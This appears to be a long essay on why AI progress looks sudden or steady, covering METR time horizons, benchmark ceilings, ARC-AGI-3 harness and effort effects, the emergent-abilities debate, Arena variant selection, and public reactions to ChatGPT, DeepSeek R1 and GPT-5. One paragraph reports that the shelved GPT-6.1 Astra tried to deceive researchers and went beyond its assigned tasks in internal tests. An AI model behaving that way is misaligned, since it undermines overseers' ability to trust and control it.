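People who had been extrapolating the trend were much less surprised. Wildeford had forecast a time horizon of 2 hours and 54 minutes, with a 90% range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR's first estimate fell well inside that range, and he left his forecast for more advanced AI unchanged. GPT-5's gain on the ECI was also roughly in line with the trend. Wildeford did not think GPT-5 was a triumph, though. It scored below Claude Opus 4.1 on a well-known test of software repair and did not beat xAI's Grok 4 on a test of abstract reasoning.

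The reactions differed partly because people were making different comparisons. As Obsolete points out, people remember GPT-4 as a leap over much older technology, but they judged GPT-5 against rival models from the previous few months. By the time GPT-5 came out, at least 136 newer models had outscored GPT-4 on one composite of benchmarks.

Two days after the launch, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Obsolete connects the model's reception to Trump's decision soon afterwards to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. The timing is poor evidence that the reception led to the decision, but Sacks did treat the release as evidence about the pace of AI.

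### What had come out in between

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3, along with several smaller models. METR's estimates for three of them show when the gain reached the public.

| Model | Released | Original horizon, minutes | Revised horizon, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 | 5 |
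| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 |

On either set of estimates, more than 85% of the doublings in horizon between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had already happened by the release of o3. GPT-5 came out sixteen weeks later, with a horizon about 1.5 or 1.8 times as long as o3's, depending on the estimates. The improvement that August was modest for people who had used every model as it came out, but anyone who had last used the original GPT-4 saw the whole increase since then at once.

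OpenAI's choice of which model to call GPT-5 greatly affected the apparent size of the leap from GPT-4 but barely changed the rate. If it had given the name to o3, the rise on the original estimates would have been 17-fold over 25 months instead of 25-fold over 29 months. Both are about one doubling every 6 months. Obsolete suggests that o3 would have seemed worthier of the name when OpenAI first demonstrated it, in December 2024, because it beat the best earlier results on some of the hardest mathematics, programming and science tests by more than ten percentage points.

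The average of one doubling every 4.9 months, on the revised estimates, covers a slow period and a fast one. The table shows both, but a comparison of only GPT-4 and GPT-5 would miss them. In the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the horizon rose by only about half a doubling. In the next 11 months, up to o3, it doubled more than four times, or about once every two and a half months.

The exact figures are uncertain. GPT-4o's horizon could be anywhere from 3 to 10 minutes, and other companies' models filled part of the gap between it and o3. But METR finds the same pattern across all the leading models it tested, with a revised doubling time of 131 days if the fit starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. The similar doubling times of 6.6 and 6.2 months are therefore good evidence that GPT-5 was not a slowdown, but weak evidence that progress was steady, because progress did accelerate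 between the two releases.

### The case that progress had slowed

The critics' better arguments came from benchmarks. The *New Scientist* article claimed that, on many benchmarks, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller than the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4. When Obsolete asked the article's author, Alex Wilkins, which benchmarks he meant, he replied that comparing models released years apart is difficult, and named two. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86%, and GPT-5 scored only a few points higher. On HumanEval, a programming test, the three models scored 0%, 67% and 93.4%.

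The figures support his sentence but not the headline. A model that starts at 86% cannot gain another 42 points. Measured by the share of HumanEval problems failed, GPT-5's improvement was larger than GPT-4's. GPT-4 cut that share from 100% to 33%, a factor of three, and GPT-5 cut it to under 7%, a factor of five.

Obsolete responded by citing results on harder tests. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software faults, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 9.3%, and OpenAI reported nearly 97% for GPT-5 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5. These results are a fair reply to the claim that progress had stopped, but they don't settle whether GPT-4 or GPT-5 was the bigger leap. Earlier models scored so low on these tests that GPT-5 had room for a large gain, just as GPT-4 did on MMLU and HumanEval.

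Epoch AI compared GPT-3 with GPT-4 and GPT-4 with GPT-5, using different benchmarks for each step, and found dramatic improvements both times. It chose tests that people cited widely in each period and that the earlier model struggled with. A large gain is likely on any test chosen that way, so the result cannot show that the two steps were equal. Epoch AI could not find the original GPT-4's scores on three of the tests, one of science questions and two of mathematics, so it used scores from later versions, which probably makes GPT-5's gain look smaller than it was. For one of the mathematics tests, the substitute was a version of GPT-4 Turbo released more than a year after GPT-4. Epoch AI calls its approach naive and said it planned a more objective analysis.

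Critics also argue that companies have changed how they improve their models. Newport makes this case in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, a summary of an article he wrote for *The New Yorker* after the launch. He attributes the leaps that produced GPT-3 and GPT-4 to larger *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. After GPT-4, he argues, further growth brought diminishing returns, and companies turned to *post-training*, which refines a pretrained model for particular kinds of task. He compares this to tuning a car instead of building a better one, and expects it to produce narrower gains.

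The estimate that GPT-5 used less computing power than GPT-4.5 fits this account, but there is another explanation. According to Epoch AI, from about September 2024 new post-training methods for reasoning models let a company reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. OpenAI was in a hurry, and the methods were probably not mature enough to use on a model as large as GPT-4.5, so OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. If that is right, GPT-5 is weak evidence on whether another hundredfold increase would have worked, because OpenAI didn't try one. GPT-4.5 is better evidence for Newport, since it was an attempt at a bigger model and the results disappointed even OpenAI. Altman said in advance that it "won't crush benchmarks".

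Newport's point about narrower gains is harder to answer. Post-training works best where a program can check the answer, as it often can in software and mathematics. Wildeford, who thought GPT-5 was on trend, notes that benchmarks also favour such tasks, so they may exaggerate a model's general improvement. METR's tasks are mostly technical too, so a 25-fold rise in time horizon is strong evidence of progress in software but shows little about writing or medical advice. Marcus told Newport that he did not hear many companies say that the 2025 models were a lot more useful than the 2024 ones.

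The warnings of a plateau were poor forecasts, though. METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months, is much shorter than either of those calculated above.

### GPT-6 Astra and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The next whole number was also a choice. On 1 August 2026, the technology news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI had not yet decided whether to call its coming model GPT-6 or GPT-5.7, according to an extract on the web page *GPT 6*. The model came out on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, has the subtitle "A new generation of intelligence", which would have been hard to use for a model called GPT-5.7.

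GPT-6 Astra arrived 13 months after GPT-5. According to press coverage of METR's November figures, it can finish tasks about a working week long. If that means 40 hours, its time horizon is about 11 times GPT-5's revised 214 minutes. This rise is smaller than either of the two before it but much faster, with the horizon doubling about every 3.7 months. The calculation is rough because METR may have changed its tasks again since January, but only a very large error would make this the slowest of the three steps.

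Smaller version changes are no more consistent. OpenAI sells a cheaper line of models called Sol alongside Astra. Figures from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis imply that GPT-6 Sol, at half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 1 point higher on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) then reported a further gain of 4 points. The change from 5.6 to 6 therefore brought a quarter of the improvement of the change from 6 to 6.1. GPT-6.1 Sol came out seven days after GPT-6 Sol, which is too short a gap to give a meaningful rate of progress.

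OpenAI had also planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and expected it to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). In internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

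The next Astra model that customers could use was GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls it the company's "new frontier model for your hardest projects". Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra's release, put the new model 5 points above GPT-6 Astra.

Cancelling a release makes the next visible step larger because the public waits longer for it. Suppose OpenAI's best model had improved steadily over those 75 days, and that GPT-6.1 Astra had come out on 15 October. The public would have seen a rise of 2.8 points after 42 days and another of 2.2 points after 33 more. Without the October release, they see a single rise of 5 points. The rate is about 24 points a year in both cases, but the improvement per release is roughly twice as large when the October release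 is cancelled.

The steady path is only an assumption. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as large an improvement as OpenAI expected, it might have scored 4 points above GPT-6 Astra, leaving 1 point for GPT-6.2 Astra. The cancellation would then have hidden a burst of progress followed by a lull. OpenAI may also have accepted somewhat lower capability in the later model to make it safer. Without a published score for the shelved model, outsiders can't tell which of these happened.

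The 5 points depend on the choice of test. On Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents, GPT-6.2 Astra scored the same as GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points below GPT-6.1 Sol, largely because it more often left key facts out of its answers to questions about software.

The gap also widened only within OpenAI's series. By 17 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had both passed GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, and Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone who always used the highest-scoring model from any company would therefore have seen no increase in score from the release of GPT-6.2 Astra.

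## How benchmark scores and launch reports enlarge a step

Most benchmarks report a percentage, so when a line of models improves at a constant rate, its score on a hard new test will barely change at first, then rise quickly, then level off. The same amount of improvement can therefore look like nothing or like a breakthrough, even when releases are evenly spaced. Companies distort the results further at launch by choosing which older model, tests and settings to show.

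### Steady progress on a percentage scale

A percentage is a *bounded score*: it cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%. The table shows calculated scores for five models, each two units better than the last, on a test with a difficulty of 0. The scores come from the logistic curve behind the ECI, with its steepness α set to 1.

| Ability | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | |
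| −2 | 12% | 10 |
| 0 | 50% | 38 |
| 2 | 88% | 38 |
| 4 | 98% | 10 |

Anyone who saw only the scores would think progress became almost four times as fast after the second model and slowed sharply after the fourth. If the company never released the second model, the public would see the score go from 2% to 50%, and might reasonably conclude that the new model can do something its predecessor could not at all.

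The slope of the curve at a score *p* is α × p × (1 − p), where α is the steepness, so a small gain in ability adds about 13 times as many points at 50% as at 2%. A model line has to gain about eight units of ability to climb from 2% to 98% when α is 1, but only about four when α is 2.

A single benchmark can't show how fast AI is progressing, because its scores depend on the product of α (the test's steepness) and the rate of progress. Slow progress on a steep test therefore looks exactly like fast progress on a shallow one. Combining many tests, as the ECI does, helps separate steepness from the rate of progress.

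An analyst can undo the curve by converting each score p to its *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The five scores above then become −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 again. The conversion is accurate only to the extent that the curve is logistic, and it magnifies small errors in scores near 0% and 100%.

Models that differ a lot in ability can get similar scores at the bottom of the curve. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, makes a series of puzzle tests that are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on the first test and o1-pro scored 23%, but on the second test they scored 3.0% and 0.9%. The foundation does not treat scores below 5% on the second test as meaningful, and in May 2025 every model on its list was below 5%. A company could have made a lot of progress that spring without reaching 5%.

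### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 79% in eight months

The third test in the series, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small games played on a grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. At least two untrained members of the public finished each game. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading AI model scored below 1%.

The table gives some of the scores since then, all from the foundation's standard setup and on games it keeps private. Other models came out in between, so the rows are not necessarily successive records.

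| Model | Score reported, 2026 | Score | Gain in points | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | | −5.3 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.3 | −2.5 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 22.4 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 32.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 16.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The first score is from the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the last is from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, also released in November, scored 70.3%.

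GPT-6 Astra made the largest gain in percentage points. In log-odds, the largest gain was the rise from 0.5% to 7.8%, and each later gain in the table was smaller than the one before. The same scores can therefore be used to argue that the breakthrough came in September, or that it came by July and progress has slowed since.

I would not trust the log-odds version much either, because small changes in the lowest scores shift it so much. At launch, The Decoder reported 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the April version of the paper gives 0.50%. That quarter of a percentage point is a difference of 0.7 in log-odds, almost as much as the rise from GPT-6 Astra to Claude Fable 5.2. Between the two reports, the foundation had made its scoring slightly more lenient. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* puts the effect at about half a percentage point, which is trivial for a model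 at 50% but enough to double the score of a model at 0.5%. The new scoring cannot fully explain the changes, because GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%.

The scoring rules also make the rise steeper. For each level of a game that a model completes, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful human took by the number the model took, and squares the result. A model that takes four times as many actions as the human scores 6% for the level. Halving its actions quadruples the score to 25%, and halving them again, to match the human, quadruples it to 100%.

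Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last five fifteenths. A model that clears the first level of every game, but takes twice as many actions as a person, scores 1.7% overall. One that clears the first three levels as efficiently as a person scores 40%. The foundation had good reasons for these rules, since a model can sometimes pass the first levels, which are tutorials, by luck, and it wanted to penalise blind trial and error. But the rules push weak models' scores towards zero, and scores rise quickly once models improve beyond that range.

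Some evidence suggests that the models' ability itself has a threshold. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more actions than people even after it could finish the games. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, leading models instead show "a more binary-like pattern", in which a model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works. If so, a model's result on each game tends to go from very poor to very good. The total score can still rise smoothly if models come to understand different games at different times, but it will jump if one new model comes to understand most of them at once.

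ARC Prize thinks that this is roughly what happened, and calls GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change in frontier model capabilities". That is a fair description of the scores. The higher-scoring models are better at these games, and the improvement since March has been very fast. But this improvement is much weaker evidence that AI in general sped up. Between March and November, the best score in the table rose by 6.6 in log-odds. At the ECI trend of 14 points a year, models would gain 9.3 points in those eight months. A steady trend would therefore produce the entire rise on any test where each ECI point adds about 0.7 to the log-odds. We can't tell from ARC-AGI-3 scores alone whether the test is that steep.

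### The dispute over emergent abilities

A few years earlier, researchers had a similar argument about jumps plotted against model size instead of date. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On some tasks, such as arithmetic with several digits, scores stayed close to zero for small models, then rose sharply for large ones.

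Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of this suddenness came from the researchers' own choices: the metric, test sets that were too small, and too few large models.

Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then *p*⁵.

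| Chance of getting each digit right | Answers entirely right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

Accuracy on each digit rises by 20 percentage points from one model to the next, so the number of wrong digits falls evenly. But a researcher who gives credit only for a perfect answer sees almost no improvement at first and then a sharp rise.

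Small test sets hide early progress. The weakest model in this example gets about one answer in 400 right, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. A researcher could easily mistake that score for a complete lack of ability.

The shortage of large models creates the same sampling problem as infrequent releases. Schaeffer and colleagues had access to only four models of the GPT-3 family, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest. Any change between those two sizes had to appear on the chart as a single step.

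"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested on real models whether all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual improvement look sudden. The GPT-3 family's sudden improvement at multiplication and addition became gradual when the score counted wrong digits instead of perfect answers. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks on which other researchers had reported emergent abilities, more than 92% of the reported cases involved one of two all-or-nothing metrics. The paper also describes producing "emergent" abilities on purpose in image-recognition models, for example by giving credit only if a model classified every image in a set correctly.

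BIG-Bench also gives researchers many chances to find a sharp rise by luck. According to the paper, it has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations.

The paper's claim was narrower than its title suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that their point concerned some of the cases reported so far, and that language models might still have emergent abilities. They also discussed another possible cause. A task may need several small skills together, so a model that has learned all but one of them cannot do the task until it learns the last one.

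The most substantial reply was *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024). They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and plotted test results against *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the 12 datasets, results improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, results stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

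The threshold is hard to attribute to the metric or to a shortage of data points. For three of the models, Du and colleagues tested dozens of versions saved during training, so they had many points on both sides of the threshold. For the two sets of exam questions, they also replaced the all-or-nothing score with the probability the model gave the right answer, and the threshold remained.

The threshold still appeared, but less clearly, when Du and colleagues used their other continuous metric, the Brier score, which measures the error in the probabilities a model gives to all the possible answers. That score was already improving before the threshold. Du and colleagues point out that it can improve without better performance on the task. For instance, a model's Brier score improves if it stops giving high probabilities to wrong answers and spreads them evenly across the options, even though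 it is no better at picking the right answer.

Past the threshold, results climbed gradually as the loss continued to fall, rather than jumping all at once. The start of the climb can still surprise a forecaster, because the earlier flat results don't show when it will come. A long gap between releases would make even this gradual climb look like a step.

Later reviews have not settled the dispute, partly because the two sides use the word "emergent" differently. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks sudden under a pass-or-fail metric but gradual under a finer one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) suggests that the answer depends on what counts as mastering the task, not just on the metric's mathematical form. This seems right to me. The number of wrong digits is more useful to a forecaster because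 it gives warning. But someone who needs the correct total on an invoice can't use an answer with one wrong digit, so for them the sudden rise in perfect answers is real.

### Recomputing a launch result

GPT-6 Astra shows how much the choices made at launch can matter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI announced the model with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The same model scored 62.7% on the standard setup, and ARC Prize published both figures on launch day.

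The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can remember and which tools it can use. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises old material when the conversation gets too long.

OpenAI's previous model on this test was GPT-5.6 Sol, from July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, on the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-5.5, from April, scored 0.4%. The apparent gain depends on which scores are compared.

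| Older model, standard setup | Gain to GPT-6 Astra, adapted setup (99.9%) | Gain to GPT-6 Astra, standard setup (62.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (0.4%) | 99.5 points | 62.3 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (7.8%) | 92.1 points | 54.9 points |
| Claude Opus 5 (30.2%) | 69.7 points | 32.5 points |

The gain over OpenAI's previous model, on the same setup, is 54.9 points instead of 92.1. For people who use the best model from any company, the gain is 32.5 points, about a third of the largest figure in the table. That is still a very large improvement in about six weeks.

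The standard setup is not necessarily fair. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, both keep the model's reasoning and summarise old material, so the adapted harness is closer to what customers get. François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, largely accepted this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use, provided the tester reports them clearly.

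But then the older model has to be tested with the same settings. On the public practice games, they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. If they had raised its score by the same proportion on the private games, it would have scored about 22% there, and GPT-6 Astra's gain on the adapted setup would be about 77 points. This is only a rough guess, since the private games are harder. The gain looks large on either setup, but it is a mistake to compare the old score from one with the new score from the other.

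A change of harness can produce a step even without a new model. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. With this harness, the model scored 95% on the public games. So in July 2026 the same model had scores of 13%, 38% and 95% on the same games.

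Gains from a specially built harness do not always carry over to other tasks, which is why the ARC Prize Foundation keeps such harnesses off its official leaderboard. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

### Effort, and the choice of tests

Many recent models have a setting for how long they reason before they answer. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at the maximum. At low effort, it would have trailed Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, and the launch would have looked like a setback. (With reasoning turned off altogether it scored 35.2%, twice as much as at low effort, so the setting does not work like a simple dial.)

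Charts of progress over time often mix effort levels. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, a collection of logic puzzles, GPT-5.1 at medium effort cost $0.28 per attempt and GPT-5.2 at very high effort cost $5.07, according to the blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially*. The difference between their scores therefore includes any gain from spending 18 times as much. The extra spending may be worth it, and newer models may be better at using it, but it is a separate cause of the step.

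The choice of tests has an effect too, even if every score is accurate. Suppose that a new model is two units better than the old one and that the company runs it on five tests of different difficulty:

| Old score | New score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12% | 10 |
| 12% | 50% | 38 |
| 27% | 73% | 46 |
| 50% | 88% | 38 |
| 88% | 98% | 10 |

The average gain is 28 points. If the company leaves out the first test as too hard and the last as too easy, the average rises to 41. The company can do this honestly, because the middle tests are the most informative, but they are also where any given improvement looks biggest. A reader comparing this launch with an earlier one should therefore check whether both use the same tests and whether the scores start from a similar level.

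### The best of several variants

Companies usually have several candidate versions of a model before a launch, and they may publish only the best one's result. On Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, people compare two anonymous answers to a question and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to calculate a rating for each model, much like a chess rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many private variants there without having to publish all the scores, including 27 from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models.

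Such a choice favours lucky scores, just as a best-so-far line does. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097.

Arena objected that the error margins of the identical copies overlap, so the gap between their scores is statistical noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a company that tests many variants and keeps the best score is exploiting such noise.

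Arena's objection to the claimed size of the effect is stronger. The paper summarizes its simulations as showing a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants. Elsewhere, it reports about 50 points for 20 variants, although more variants should produce a larger gain. Arena says the figure depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimates a gain of 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

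The ratings of the identical copies had margins of about 20 points either way. If those are 95% margins, the highest-rated of 27 equally good variants would score roughly 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead means people prefer the model in about 53% of comparisons, compared with 64% for a 100-point lead. This suggests that luck alone could change the order of closely matched models but could hardly create a large step.

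Arena also points out that the chosen variant may be better, not just luckier. But it may be better only at winning votes on Arena, and Singh and colleagues warned that customers might not get the version on the leaderboard.

Arena still lets companies test several private variants, according to the April 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Arena now marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. These votes should remove most of the luck from the published rating, though a launch-day announcement may still quote the preliminary one.

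This kind of selection enlarges a step only if the company did more of it than for its previous release, for example by testing 27 variants instead of two.

### When the score hides progress

Near 100%, benchmark scores make a step look smaller. A model two units better than one that already scores 98% gains less than two points. Epoch AI notes that going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder and more significant than going from 50% to 55%. The gain from 90% to 95% is nearly four times as large in log-odds, and it halves the number of errors.

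Before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models had already scored 93% on MMLU and 99% on HumanEval, respectively, which left little room for higher scores on either benchmark.

The flat top of the curve is easy to misread. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticises Ethan Mollick, a professor of management, for fitting exponential curves to percentage scores. His curve for GDPval, a test of professional work, stood at 87% in early March 2026 and was on course to pass 100% in late April. The post notes that a score above 100% is impossible and that an S-shaped curve suits such data better.

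The S-shape does not show that AI itself is improving more slowly, although the post goes on to take it as evidence of that. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the scores on Mollick's chart rose from about 12% to 94%. Scores would level off near the top even if progress were perfectly steady, and they would do so sooner if it were speeding up.

ARC-AGI-3 has already reached this stage on the adapted setup. GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% on that setup at every effort level, and did slightly better at high effort than at the maximum. On the standard setup, its scores differed by up to 45 points between effort levels. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, it reached 100% on the adapted setup, 0.1 points above GPT-6 Astra's best result, and gained 7.6 points on the standard setup.

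## When the public first meets a capability

Most people do not try every new model. Someone who opens a chatbot once a year sees a year of progress at each visit, whether companies released two models in between or twenty. At the ECI trend of 14 points a year, that is a step of about 14 points. Someone who tried every record-setting reasoning model as it came out would have seen the same trend in steps of about 2 points, because they would have tried new models about seven times as often.

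Daily use doesn't necessarily shorten this gap, because many people stay with whichever model the app gives them. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, has argued that how fast progress looks depends on the kind of model someone follows. In Mowshowitz's (2025) summary, *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, progress looks slowest in quick, cheap models, faster in reasoning models, and fastest in the most expensive models and those that companies keep for internal use.

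People can also miss progress because their questions are too easy. Mowshowitz notes that models already answer many simple requests so well that a more intelligent model could barely do better. Such requests work like a benchmark on which every recent model scores close to 100%. Someone who asks nothing harder may think AI has stalled, and then think it has suddenly improved when they first try a difficult task.

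### ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late November 2022 as a "research preview" and did not expect a hit. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), based on interviews with four people who worked on the chatbot, reports that most of the technology was not new. ChatGPT was GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI had released months before, with extra training for conversation. OpenAI had also released a close relative, InstructGPT, in January. Software developers could build these models into their own programs, but OpenAI had not pitched them to the public.

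Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told Heaven that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. John Schulman, a co-founder, said ChatGPT's scores on standard benchmarks were not substantially different from those models' scores. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, told the investment firm a16z that ChatGPT and the developers' version were "fundamentally the same technology". The company's staff had seen the improvements arrive gradually. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said, "We forget how surprising they can be for the outside world".

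Less than four months after ChatGPT came out, its new users were surprised again, by GPT-4. OpenAI already had this far more capable model when it launched ChatGPT, as Obsolete points out. METR's original time horizons were 9 seconds for GPT-3, 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 and about 5 minutes for GPT-4. Someone who dated GPT-3.5 to the launch of ChatGPT would have seen the time horizon double twice in 30 months and then three times in less than four months, which looks like a more than tenfold acceleration.

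Dating the same ability to January 2022, when developers first had something close to it, gives two doublings of the horizon in 20 months and then three in 14, which shrinks the acceleration to about twofold. Even that could be measurement error. If GPT-3.5's true horizon was 72 seconds, which is within METR's usual margin of error, the horizon doubled about every seven months throughout.

### DeepSeek R1

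On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model. Within a week, its iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT's, although few people in the West had heard of DeepSeek six months earlier, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The share price of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, fell about 17%.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought people were reacting to the wrong model. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argued that R1 essentially replicated OpenAI's o1, whose first version was already four months old. He thought the real innovation was DeepSeek-V3, the cheaply trained model that R1 was built on. V3 had come out a month before R1 and received much less attention.

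Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level was falling about fourfold a year. V3 came roughly a year after the American models he compared it with, and he judged it worse than them by the equivalent of a twofold difference in cost. Together, these two factors mean that a model like V3 could cost about an eighth as much and still be on trend. DeepSeek reported a cost of about $6 million, and Amodei put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's at "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million, V3 cost a fifth as much, a smaller saving than the trend would predict.

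The conclusion depends heavily on the fourfold figure, which Amodei calls a guess. In a 2020 paper, his team estimated the gain from better algorithms at 1.68-fold a year. At that rate, the expected saving would be only 3.4-fold, and V3 would have beaten the trend. Amodei thinks the rate has risen since, and the older figure leaves out better hardware, so something nearer four is plausible. But he ran a competing company and was writing to defend restrictions on chip sales to China.

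A post on Hugging Face, *Anthropic CEO: is DeepSeek-R1 a revolution in AI?*, disputes Amodei's comparison. It says that the Claude 3.5 Sonnet that beat V3 at programming was an updated version, so DeepSeek was less far behind than Amodei implied. It also argues that open Chinese models and closed American models follow separate curves, and that the Chinese curve had caught up. This is compatible with Amodei's argument, because the cost of AI across the industry can follow its old trend while one group of companies gains on another. Amodei also agreed that it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to show the expected savings. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, adds that R1 was the first model to publicly match o1, ahead of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Hugging Face post forecast that Chinese models might soon take the lead, but none had set an ECI record by September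 2026.

Much of the shock came from people who had not followed earlier progress. Amodei told ChinaTalk that many people began paying attention because the company was Chinese, and that they "had missed many of the previous steps". The app's design probably added to the shock. R1 showed users its reasoning, while o1 showed only the final answer, so many people were seeing a model think through a problem for the first time.

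### Free users and GPT-5

By August 2025, reasoning models had been on sale for almost a year, but few ChatGPT users chose them. On 10 August, three days after GPT-5 launched, Sam Altman posted that the share of users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers (Dataconomy, *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power*, 2025). Willison (2025) took the old figures as a sign that few people had ever used the menu to switch from GPT-4o to a better model.

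These are daily shares, so we can't tell from them exactly how many people were trying a reasoning model for the first time. But many must have been, because the share rose from under 1% to 7% within days.

The size of the step depended on which model each person had been using the week before. On METR's revised estimates, GPT-5's time horizon was 1.8 times o3's, so a subscriber who had been using o3 got less than one doubling. It was 43 times GPT-4o's, so someone moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5's full reasoning got more than five doublings. Most free users did not get that much, since 93% of them still used no reasoning on a given day. Mowshowitz thinks many critics made the same mistake as these users, judging GPT-5 by its quick default answers when they should have tested the reasoning version.

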